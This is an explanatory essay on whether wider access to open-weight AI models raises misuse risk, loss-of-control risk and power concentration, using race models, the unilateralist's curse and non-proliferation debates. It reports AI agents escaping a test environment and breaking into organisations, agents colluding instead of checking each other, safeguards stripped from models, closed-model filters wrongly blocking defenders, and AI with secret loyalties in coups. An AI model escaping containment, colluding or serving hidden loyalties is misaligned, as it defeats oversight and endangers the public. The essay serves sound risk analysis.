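1. Identify the threat. The gang removes the model's refusals, breaks into dozens of hospital networks and disables their records until somebody pays. Some patients die because their treatment is delayed.
2. Assess the risk that already exists. Gangs attacked hospitals long before they had capable AI. In 2021 a ransomware attack led Ireland's health service to shut down its computer systems nationwide. Today's gangs could also misuse a closed model or an older open-weight one.
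3. Assess existing defences. Hospitals can keep backups, install updates and practise working on paper, and police can pursue the gang. A closed model's developer could also ban the gang's accounts, but nobody can do this once the gang has its own copy of GLM-5.3.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. GLM-5.3 is much better at writing browser exploits than Kimi K3 appeared to be a few weeks earlier. However, Anthropic's September cases mostly began with stolen passwords and unpatched devices, so better exploits might not address a gang's main difficulty. No published trial compares criminals who have the model with criminals who don't.
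5. Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk. Software companies can use the same model to find flaws and fix them. Hospitals may still be slow to install the fixes, particularly on old medical equipment.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. This assessment assumes that the gang can run or rent the model, that it wants to attack many hospitals together, and that staff could keep most patients alive without their computers.

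On this evidence, GLM-5.3 probably makes break-ins somewhat easier and more frequent. There is much less reason to think it lets people carry out a deadly simultaneous attack that they could not have attempted before.

Motives could limit the change further. Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl argue in RUSI's *Beyond the Hype* that cybercriminals usually innovate when they lose a source of income, rather than when a new technology appears. A gang that earns enough from its current methods has little reason to try something that would kill patients and attract far more police attention. The argument applies less well to governments and terrorist groups, which may want deaths or disruption more than money.

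The answer also depends on what the model is compared with. GLM-5.3 adds a lot compared with a world without AI, but much less compared with the models that were public the week before its release. People using Kapoor and colleagues' framework have to state their comparison openly, but they still have to choose it themselves, and the framework was designed to assess threats that somebody has already thought of.

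### When defenders have the same model

Wider access also gives AI models to people who want to prevent attacks. The offence-defence balance describes whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more when both have it. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses simple models of ground invasions and of cyber attacks on software flaws to show that when both sides invest more, the extra investment favours attackers at first and defenders later.

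A simplified example shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each independently find any one flaw with probability p. The defender fixes everything it finds. The attacker can then use only the flaws that it found and the defender missed, and the expected number of these is 100 × p × (1 − p).

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Expected number of usable flaws |
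|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

Moderately good tools help the attacker, because both sides find many flaws but often different ones, while very good tools help the defender, who finds nearly all of them in time. But in the bottom row, an attacker who needs only one usable flaw would still have about a 63% chance of finding one, so the defender's search has to be very close to perfect.

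The example also assumes that defenders search as hard as attackers and that users install fixes immediately. These assumptions might be nearly true for a web browser, but they might not hold for an old industrial control system. Wider access could therefore make well-maintained software safer while putting everyone who is slow to update at greater risk of attack.

The Hugging Face attack is an example of defenders needing access. When the company tried to analyse what OpenAI's agents had done, the safeguards on closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, wrongly flagged the work as an attempted exploit and blocked it. CBS News reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to help with the investigation instead. Companies defending open weights similarly argued in a July letter that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use.

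This case shows that a safeguard designed to stop attackers can also obstruct their victims when they most need help. Any estimate of the harm that open-weight models cause should therefore also account for the attacks they help people stop or recover from. But one case can't show that these models help defenders more than attackers overall.

Defence against a pandemic is much slower. A software company can send a fix to every customer over the internet, but a vaccine has to be tested in trials, manufactured and given to billions of people. The first covid vaccines were ready extraordinarily quickly, within a year of the virus's discovery, but millions of people had no access to them for much longer. The Cipher Brief suggests that AI could shorten vaccine development, but it could not make manufacturing or vaccination as fast as a software update.

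Some protection can be in place before an attack, such as stocks of masks, cleaner indoor air and systems that detect outbreaks early. These measures depend much more on public spending than on who has the best model. Wider access to capable models could help a competent attacker create a virus, but it does little to protect ordinary people from one.

The case for wide access is therefore much stronger for cybersecurity than for biology. It is weakest for models that could help someone make a pathogen spread more easily, because defenders might not learn of an attack until many people had caught the disease.

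### The Belfer Center's predictions

Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* in October 2026. In it, Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock and colleagues try to predict how AI might first enable a major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack. They assume the attack has already happened and work backwards to the mistakes by developers, distributors and governments that allowed it. They end with nine falsifiable predictions about the attack and two hypothetical scenarios.

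Casper explained some of the group's expectations in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). The group counts a terrorist attack as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Some frontier AI laws use some of the same thresholds to define a critical incident or critical risk. An attack could easily meet the group's definition without being a catastrophe on the scale that concerns Gladstone, so even a correct prediction would only partly support the larger claim.

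Casper thinks the kind of attack is not too hard to predict, since companies and government institutes already focus on biological, chemical and cyber risks. He expects the attacker to use either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed frontier model. He considers a closed model very secure against misuse, though not perfectly, when its developer combines the best available safeguards. By contrast, he estimates that someone could remove an open-weight model's safeguards or strengthen its harmful abilities for a few thousand dollars at most.

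This prediction is plausible but would be hard to test fairly. An investigator might call a closed model poorly safeguarded simply because an attacker had used it successfully. And if the attacker ran an open-weight model on a private machine, there might be no record that they had used any model. The prediction would be more informative if outsiders rated the safeguards of every major closed model before an attack.

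Some evidence also indicates that closed models are less secure against ordinary terrorism than Casper's description suggests. On 18 November, the US Government Accountability Office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all given its investigators viable plans for terrorist attacks, including mass-casualty bombings and attacks on the electrical grid, according to Homeland Security Newswire. A viable plan is far from a successful attack, but the result suggests that safeguards are weaker outside the areas developers concentrate on. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to give conventional attacks about as much importance as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. A conventional attack planned with a chatbot could kill more than 50 people, but the Belfer predictions would not cover it.

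Casper sees credible risks within months or a year or two, "if not now". He suggests that open-weight models could match the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026, based on a typical lag of about six months. This prediction about capability is reasonable given the measured lags, but the timing of an attack also depends on when someone decides to carry one out.

Casper goes further and argues that "something's eventually going to happen", because any harmful capability that can exist will eventually spread. If attacks happen at a constant average rate r per year, the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−rt). With the invented rate of 0.01, this is about 10% over ten years and 63% over a century. An attack therefore becomes very likely over a long enough period if the rate doesn't fall. But better defences could lower the rate during that century, and the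 claim that an attack will eventually happen is compatible with almost any level of risk this year.

### Why nobody can fill in the real numbers

These arguments would be easier to settle if someone could estimate the factors in the product. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dark Speculation* why this is difficult for AI. Researchers studying a new drug know what liver damage looks like and can count how often it occurs. For AI, nobody has a complete list of the possible disasters, so there is no defined set of outcomes to assign probabilities to.

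The risk depends on how much damage attacks do as well as how often they happen, and that damage could vary enormously. Carpenter and colleagues begin with a standard insurance model, in which the total loss over a period is the sum of the losses from each event. If events happen r times a year on average, and their losses are independent of how many occur, the expected loss over t years is r × t × the average loss per event. The average loss is no easier to estimate than the rate, since one pandemic could do more damage than thousands of cyber attacks.

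The lack of a catastrophic attack so far is not very informative either. If attacks occurred at random at a constant rate, four years without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.75 a year. An average of one catastrophe every two years would still be consistent with that record. A constant rate is also unrealistic, because models have improved greatly over those four years. Carpenter and colleagues warn of the Lucretius problem, the tendency to judge future dangers only from past experience.

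Each factor in the product is hard to estimate. Download figures don't show how many people use a model, because one copy can serve thousands of customers. People who want to cause mass harm are too rare and secretive to count with surveys. Laboratory trials measure how well novices perform selected tasks under supervision, but the relevant chance of success is that of someone with a real motive, unknown skills and perhaps years to work on the problem.

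The uncertainties also multiply. If each of the three factors behind the invented estimate of 0.01 attacks a year could be ten times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from one attack in 100,000 years to ten attacks a year. People who accept the same formula and the same published evidence can therefore disagree about whether the danger is urgent.

Carpenter and colleagues propose improving the guesses by having one team write detailed scenarios and insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate each scenario's probability and losses. Decision-makers would then combine the results, and the teams would repeat the process as they learned more. Insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In 2024 a US government programme asked them to estimate their losses from a hypothetical radioactive car bomb at a specified street corner in Atlanta.

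Details like these can expose a weak argument, because a vague story about a terrorist with a chatbot may become less convincing once a scenario writer has to say who obtains the materials, what goes wrong and when the authorities might notice. The underwriters would still have no record of AI catastrophes to check their estimates against, so the first estimates would mostly be disciplined guesses. They would be more useful for comparing scenarios, such as an open-weight model that helps with hacking and one that helps with virology, than for forecasting how many attacks to expect.

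## Whether wider access makes loss of control more likely

People can lose control of an AI system without anyone wanting to cause harm, so an estimate that starts from the number of would-be attackers does not apply here. Wider access could still raise the risk in four ways:

- More organisations would have the chance to make a serious mistake.
- One of them would be more likely to misjudge a danger that the others had recognised.
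- Developers might cut back on safety to stay ahead of a larger number of rivals.
- More people would have to act, or agree, before anyone could stop a dangerous model.

Any one of these could be true even if the other three were false.

### More chances to fail

If n developers each have a chance p of losing control of a system in a given year, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

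1 − (1 − p)^n

If each developer independently has a 1% chance of losing control of its systems, the chance that at least one does is 4.9% with five developers and 39.5% with fifty. But if the only possible cause is a flaw that every developer's systems share, either they all fail or none do, and the chance stays at 1% however many developers there are.

Real failures are probably partly shared and partly independent. If half of each developer's 1% risk came from a shared flaw and half from its own mistakes, the total risk across fifty developers would be about 23%. The 2026 incidents fit this mixture. OpenAI and Anthropic were following a similar practice when their agents broke into real organisations during security tests. But Anthropic had connected its tests to the internet by mistake, whereas OpenAI's agents found their own way out of the test environment.

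The way a model spreads also affects how independent the failures are. A thousand companies that run unaltered copies of one open-weight model all inherit any flaw from its training, so they don't add a thousand separate chances of a training failure, but they do add separate chances of careless operation, because each company decides what its copy may do and who monitors it. Fifty developers who each train their own model add separate chances of both.

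Published investigations from many developers would show how far the formula applies. If investigators kept finding the same few causes, extra developers would add less risk than the formula implies.

### The most optimistic developer decides

A developer might also deliberately go ahead with a dangerous project that its rivals had rejected, because it judged the project safe. The project might be a training run in which AI agents design their own successors, or the release of a model's weights. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem. When any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, the most optimistic member effectively decides whether it is taken, and in a large group that member is likely to be badly wrong.

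They illustrate it with a project whose true value is V, which is negative if the project is harmful. Each of N judges estimates V with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the probability that a single judge wrongly goes ahead is 1 − F(−V), and the probability that at least one of the N does so is 1 − F(−V)^N.

If the errors follow a normal distribution and the project is harmful by one standard deviation of those errors, one judge goes ahead 16% of the time. At least one of five does so 58% of the time, and at least one of twenty 97% of the time. The judges all want what is best for everyone and are no more prone to optimism than to pessimism, so the curse can occur without greed or recklessness. Many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced wild rabbits, and one landowner, Thomas Austin, did, reportedly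 saying in 1859 that a few "could do little harm".

AI developers read the same research and run similar tests, so their judgements are not independent. Five companies that share most of their evidence might provide only two or three independent judgements. But people who think advanced AI is too dangerous to build are less likely to found a company that builds it, so the people in a position to build it are probably more optimistic than informed people in general.

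A judge who knows about the curse can correct for it by requiring a higher estimate before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if there are four judges, and harmful projects are as common as beneficial ones, each should go ahead only when its estimate is above 1 instead of above 0. For the harmful project above, this would cut the chance that any of the four goes ahead from about 50% to 9%. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* likewise argues that the curse doesn't affect every kind of agent. But to make the correction, a judge must know roughly how many others could act, which becomes harder as capable models spread. A company that expects to profit from the project also has a reason not to make the correction.

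*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who defied the majority have often benefited the world. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour conformity, but suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures. The historical record is also a poor guide to loss of control, because most past mistakes left other people able to respond.

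Researchers could measure the effect by asking several developers to independently rate the danger of the same project. If the ratings were close together, the number of developers would matter much less than it does in the model.

### Cutting safety to win a race

Developers might also accept a risk they recognise because they fear that a rival will build the AI first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

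A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ. The cost is the extra chance of causing a disaster if the team wins, which is ε/n because all the teams are equally likely to win. Teams stop adjusting when the gain equals the cost, which gives:

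s = μ/(e × n)

If this is 1 or more, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise, adding teams reduces safety, because each team is less likely to win and only the winner's carelessness matters.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case where each team knows only its own capability and the case where every team knows all the teams' capabilities. The table shows the results of their formulas with e = 0.5.

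| What each team knows | Disaster risk at μ = 1, two teams | At μ = 1, five teams | At μ = 5, two teams | At μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually means more risk, but there are two exceptions at μ = 5. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, they all take full precautions whether there are two teams or five. If each team knows only its own capability, five teams are safer than two, because only weak teams skimp on precautions and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

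In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to the case in which nobody knows anything. Developers now publish benchmark scores and follow each other's releases closely, so the bottom row is probably more realistic, even though some of the best models stay private. In that row the leading team's safety depends on its lead over the second-best team. Extra teams tend to shrink that lead, unless they are far behind.

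The finding that information makes a race more dangerous applies to information about who is ahead, not to knowledge of how to make systems safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing would make it much harder for countries, presumably the United States and China, to share safety knowledge.

### Does being first still pay?

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first team to finish wins everything. An article in Lawfare disputes this, arguing that AI competition has no finish line, that rivals quickly copy and distil whatever the leader achieves, and that AI products have few of the network effects that would keep a first mover ahead. If so, wider access could make the race less intense by making a lead less valuable.

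In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models both effects. The model covers a period that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Going faster improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up.

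| Gan's scenario | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, with an early arrival half as decisive | 29 months | 49% |
| Three labs, with a prize that does not depend on speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

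Gan took the 75% input from another group's scenario, so none of these percentages is a forecast. The comparisons between rows are more useful. In Gan's main calculation, extra labs do not add hazard simply by existing, so the rise from 53% to 81% comes entirely from racing. In another version, each lab adds its own fixed hazard. Adding labs can then make each one slow down, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

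Halving the advantage of arriving early reduces the risk slightly more than removing one of the three labs. The spread of AI capabilities could therefore make a race safer if it reduced the value of a lead enough to outweigh the risk added by extra competitors. In the extreme case where every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and Gan finds that they would all slow to the pace of the common rule.

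Actual open-weight releases are a long way from that. They arrive months after the best closed models, so the leader keeps much of its advantage, and the weights do not reveal all the research behind them. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals who could use the published findings.

Other recent economic models differ on how competition affects safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the firms devote less of it to safety and more to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can also have the opposite effect, because a firm may hold back and let its rivals discover the dangers first. They think a race to the bottom is more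 likely when firms use similar technology. Similar technology would also make the firms' failures less independent.

There is little evidence about how competition affects real behaviour. A two-player experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), reports in its title that people take more risks when they are losing. With only two players, it can't show whether adding a third would increase risk-taking. OpenAI's decisions since July are evidence to the contrary, since it twice paused training and shelved a planned model while its competitors carried on, but it did so only after serious incidents. Records of how long developers spend on safety testing would be much better evidence, particularly if they showed whether testing gets shorter when a rival catches up or when the number of close rivals grows.

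### Copies that nobody can recall

OpenAI shut down the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, encrypted it, and restricted researchers' access to it, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

If somebody discovers a dangerous tendency in a published model after its release, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone use it. Every organisation that runs a copy has to hear about the problem, believe it and act. If 10,000 organisations run the model and 99% of them replace it within a week, 100 are still running it.

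After an irrevocable release, each of the hundred remaining organisations can still switch off its own copy, so the release is not in itself a loss of control. The danger arises if a copy resists, nobody is watching it, or its operator refuses to stop. Publishing weights removes one way of recovering control afterwards, though it doesn't make a system more likely to resist people. This matters because the argument for loss of control depends heavily on whether people would recover it.

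A developer could test how serious this is by announcing a harmless flaw, publishing a corrected model and counting how many hosting companies still offered the old version a month later. Private copies would be harder to count, so the result would be a minimum.

### Getting everyone to agree to a pause

People may also want to stop the development of more capable systems before any system escapes. Barnett and Scher argued in May 2025 that the spread of AI makes this harder, even if the models that spread are useless as weapons. They reasoned that some models can help with AI research, so an organisation that gets one can do frontier development that was previously beyond it. More organisations would then have to take part in a pause, which would make it harder to arrange.

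Google DeepMind has raised part of the same concern in its safety framework, which is quoted in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025). The company warns that people could misuse a model that speeds up AI progress, causing other powerful models to spread unsafely.

A pause is harder to agree on when more parties must consent. If each party independently agrees with a probability of 90%, the chance that all of them agree is 81% for two parties, 35% for ten and about 0.5% for fifty. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse also applies to blocking an agreement. When everyone has to ratify a treaty, the most pessimistic party can block one that would benefit them all. Wider access can therefore make it more likely both that somebody starts a dangerous project and that somebody prevents a useful agreement.

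A pause might not need everyone's agreement. Governments can bind the companies in their own countries, so the number of governments may matter more than the number of developers. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reports that Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, thinks the United States and China would be enough to begin with. His view is plausible while frontier training needs huge quantities of specialised chips, which the two governments could largely monitor. It would become less plausible if AI research assistants greatly reduced the computing power required. Barnett and Scher's argument therefore depends on whether organisations without large supplies of chips could use a published model to get close to the frontier. A trial could test this by giving several small teams the same limited computing budget and giving only some of them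 a leading open-weight model.

Ball made the remark when he signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July 2026. By the next day, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, arguing that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

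The letter shows that a pause is already difficult to arrange among a handful of companies, even though many of their leaders agree that they may need one. It is weaker evidence that wider access adds to the difficulty, because these companies would compete with each other even if nobody else had a capable model. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) does report a link. American labs and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give the lead to China, where open-weight models are catching up. OpenAI endorsed "Pacing the Frontier" and also signed a letter defending open-weight models, so it evidently sees no contradiction between the two causes.

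*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds, in a model of two equally matched firms, that both pause if their capabilities are only slightly beyond what is safe, but race if they are far beyond it. If that holds for larger groups, the parties should try to agree early, when there are also likely to be fewer of them.

### Are only frontier systems dangerous?

Perhaps only the most capable systems could escape human control, and only a few companies can build those. The number of people with weaker models would then have little effect on the total risk. For example, if two frontier developers each have a 1% risk of losing control of a system and forty-eight others each have a 0.01% risk, the total is about 2.5%, and the two frontier developers account for roughly four-fifths of it.

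Developers behind the frontier catch up within months, but whether this makes their models dangerous depends on what makes a system hard to control. If a system becomes dangerous once it has certain abilities, such as copying itself to new machines and paying for them, followers' models will become dangerous soon after the leaders' do. But a system may also need to outmatch the people and software trying to contain it. In that case, a follower's model might never become dangerous in the same way, because defenders should have better models by the time it reaches today's frontier. AISI or a similar body could investigate this by running its self-replication tests on year-old open-weight models, against defences that use the newest models.

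The worst incidents of 2026 support the objection because they involved the leading laboratories' own models. Restricting public access would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never intended to release the research model responsible for most of it. The attack is therefore not, by itself, a reason to restrict open-weight models.

However, these laboratories run very many agents, sometimes without the usual safeguards, and keep records that investigators can search. Somebody whose agent misbehaved on a private computer might never notice or report it. The Trajectory Labs experiment is a partial exception. An outside company set up the agents that probed Epoch AI's website, reportedly using one of Google's closed models, so customers can create control problems with a model they didn't train. The most useful comparison would be incidents per million hours of agent activity,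 measured the same way at frontier laboratories and among people who run open-weight models.

### More people looking for faults

Wider access could also reduce the risk by letting more researchers study the models. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) quotes the July letter in favour of open weights, whose signatories say that open models let a broad community examine how they behave, find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. They add that closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure".

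In its July statement, Anthropic denies that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and argues that pre-release testing should settle such questions. Both sides have commercial interests. The letter's signatories include companies that sell chips and computing services to people who run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

The signatories are probably right that outsiders find more faults when they have the weights. The weights let them examine the calculations behind a model's answers, not just the answers. But finding a fault in a published model doesn't repair the copies already in use. The main benefit would be to later models, if they have similar faults and their developers act on the findings.

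Researchers could test how much access to a model's weights helps people find its faults by training hidden faults into several models, then giving some teams the weights and others only an online service. The results would be a strong reason to expect wider access to reduce the risk of losing control only if the teams with weights found many more of the faults and the findings carried over to frontier models.

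### Rival systems as checks on one another

If many organisations had powerful AI systems, one that escaped control would face others that could detect or block it, whereas a single dominant system would have no such competitors. One of the OpenAI employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" hopes for something like this, a "healthy ecology of minds" in which many superintelligent systems coexist.

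The July attack is discouraging because agents that might have checked each other cooperated instead. But nearly all of them ran on the same model. Systems from different developers might have less reason to cooperate, or might be better at spotting each other's deceptions.

Such checks would have to be very effective to make up for the extra chances of failure. If each developer has an independent 1% risk, going from five developers to fifty raises the chance of at least one failure from 4.9% to 39.5%. To bring it back to 4.9%, checks by rival systems would have to cut each developer's risk to about 0.1%. Independent systems make the best monitors, but they also add the most separate chances of failure.

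In a controlled experiment, researchers could put agents from several developers on the same closed network, train one of them to break out, and record how often the others report it, ignore it or help it. Repeating the experiment with copies of a single model would show how much of any protection comes from having different models and how much comes only from having many agents.

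## Whether keeping capable models in few hands would lower the risk

Restricting access to capable models might not make people safer, even if wider access makes both weaponisation and loss of control more likely. Restriction lowers the total risk only if it keeps dangerous capabilities from the wrong people for long enough to matter, and if those who still have access don't create new dangers of a similar size.

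### Seizing power with AI

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group take over a country. Anyone who attempts a coup today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and the coup fails if enough of them refuse. If AI systems could do their jobs, the plotters would no longer need their cooperation.

This could happen in several ways. A head of state could replace staff with AI systems that obey only one person. Somebody could build a secret loyalty into systems that other people later deploy, for example in an army. Or a few people could gain exclusive access to abilities such as weapons design, hacking and strategic planning. Restricting access makes exclusive control more likely and leaves fewer outsiders able to check a model for hidden loyalties.

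However, publishing weights would be poor protection against a coup. Replacing an army or a civil service would require running a huge number of copies of a model at once, and publication would give the opposition the weights but not the data centres needed to do this. The published model would probably also be months behind the ruler's. Davidson and colleagues instead want several independent bodies to have access to the strongest systems, along with audits for secret loyalties. A legislature and rival companies could use a model that the public can't download. The danger of a coup is therefore a good reason not to give one company or agency a monopoly, but a much weaker reason to publish the weights.

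Control over access in the US became more centralised in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI used to decide which organisations could use their most capable cyber models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, describes the administration taking over some of those decisions in July, although a White House official denied that it approves companies' releases. Officials who choose who gets a model could use that power to reward allies and exclude critics, though this is much less extreme than a coup.

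### Failures and attacks by those who keep access

When everybody depends on a few models, one mistake or one government order can affect everyone. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Lawfare, 2026) explains that after the June order barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic switched the models off for all its customers worldwide because it could not check each user's nationality in real time. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026) reports that such restrictions increased companies' interest in open alternatives. Restricting closed models can therefore push users towards open ones, which nobody can control in this way.

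Several competing closed providers would remove much of this weakness without anyone publishing weights. Open weights don't guarantee variety, since thousands of companies might all run the same popular model. But no distant company or government can switch off an open model, which is an advantage closed models can't match.

The people who keep access might themselves use the models as weapons. Governments are the most likely to do this, because they have armies and can ignore a developer's terms of service. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that rival states would keep each other in check, because any state that came close to AI dominance would face sabotage, from cyber attacks to strikes on its data centres, and this threat would deter states from seeking dominance. Deterrence might prevent one state from dominating the others,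 but it could also start a war if a government misjudged how close its rival was, and it would not protect citizens from their own government.

Nobody has a good estimate of how the dangers of keeping capable models in few hands compare in size with those of wide access. The dangers of restricted access depend heavily on which groups have access and who can overrule them.

### Non-proliferation, adaptation and resilience

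*Superintelligence Strategy* also argues for non-proliferation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to treat the most dangerous AI capabilities somewhat as they treat the ingredients of weapons of mass destruction. Governments would track advanced chips and license their export, developers would guard their weights against theft, and models would have safeguards against malicious users. The main aim is to keep these capabilities from terrorists and other rogue actors. Great powers would have their own models and a shared interest in preventing such models from spreading further.

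Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that trying to keep capable models in few hands is the wrong way to prevent misuse. She argues that the first developer to reach a new capability spends a great deal, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly, so keeping it from everyone else would require increasingly intrusive control over ordinary computing. She would instead build defences during what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability.

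Much depends on using that time, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a capability adds a 1% chance of catastrophe for each year it is widely available without a defence, and that a defence takes three years to build from the day the capability first appears.

| Time before the capability spreads | Added risk over ten years if people start on the defence at once | Added risk over ten years if nobody builds it |
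|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.5% | 9.1% |
| 18 months | 1.5% | 8.2% |
| 3 years | 0% | 6.8% |

Extending the delay from 6 months to 18 reduces the risk by two-fifths if people use the extra time, and by about a tenth if they don't. The reduction is at most one percentage point, so a restriction that added a 1% chance of a coup over the same ten years would cancel it out.

In practice, the delay before other models catch up has been short. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations for defensive work, but about three months later Kimi K3 matched it in completing AISI's simulated network attack. Three months is long enough to fix many flaws in a browser but far too short to replace the computers in every hospital, so preparations of that kind have to begin before the capability appears. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) makes this point, warning that disease surveillance,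 stockpiles and hardened infrastructure take years to build.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor go further than Toner. They doubt that non-proliferation can be enforced and think that trying would concentrate power and make society more fragile. They prefer resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm whichever model the attacker used. Most defences would sit outside the model. For example, a model asked to write a polite email to an employee often lacks the information to distinguish a colleague from a fraudster, but an email provider can see that the same sender has written to 10,000 strangers.

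The law firm Mishcon de Reya takes a similar view of cybersecurity. Its *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) compares the problem to cryptography, in which designers assume that the attacker knows the method and build systems that stay secure anyway. It accepts that keeping weights closed may gain time. The comparison suits software, but nobody knows how to protect the human body against every virus that someone might design.

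Resilience works best when people can survive the first attacks and learn from them. They can do this with fraud and ordinary hacking, but an engineered pandemic might kill millions before anyone had learned enough. A few months of delay could help a lot against a pandemic if governments used the time to prepare. Someone from any of the three camps could support checking who orders synthetic DNA. The camps mostly disagree about how much freedom and competition to give up for a delay.

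### Where the nuclear analogy holds

Supporters of non-proliferation often compare AI to nuclear weapons. In its *IST Statement on President Trump’s AI Action Plan and Related Executive Orders* (July 2025), the Institute for Security and Technology warned of a future in which controlling powerful models "involves risks akin to nuclear proliferation".

The comparison with nuclear weapons works fairly well for chips, because in both cases governments can control a scarce physical input. A nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is hard to make and which inspectors can weigh. Training a frontier model needs a large number of advanced chips, which few companies can make and which sit in large buildings that use a lot of power.

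Controls like those on plutonium work badly for model weights. The owner of a stolen kilogram of plutonium may notice that it is gone, but a thief can copy a file of weights without removing anything, then make a thousand more copies for almost nothing. The computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability also falls every year, while the amount of plutonium in a bomb does not. And a ban on plutonium affects most people little because they have no legitimate use for it, whereas many people have legitimate uses for capable models.

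Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Chips are the most obvious chokepoint, but the US has struggled to control even those. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that, according to licensing records, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of its H200 chips to China. Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in other countries' data centres. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that American authorities have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, over possible export violations. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

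On 16 November the Commerce Department announced a rule against such rentals. Exporters will need a licence to supply chips to any data centre that gives companies based in China or about twenty other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* puts the limit at roughly the power of 750 Nvidia H100s.

That limit on chips could delay the training of a new frontier model, but it would barely affect the use of published models that people have already downloaded. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so five can hold the 320-gigabyte weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, and 750 could hold 150 copies.

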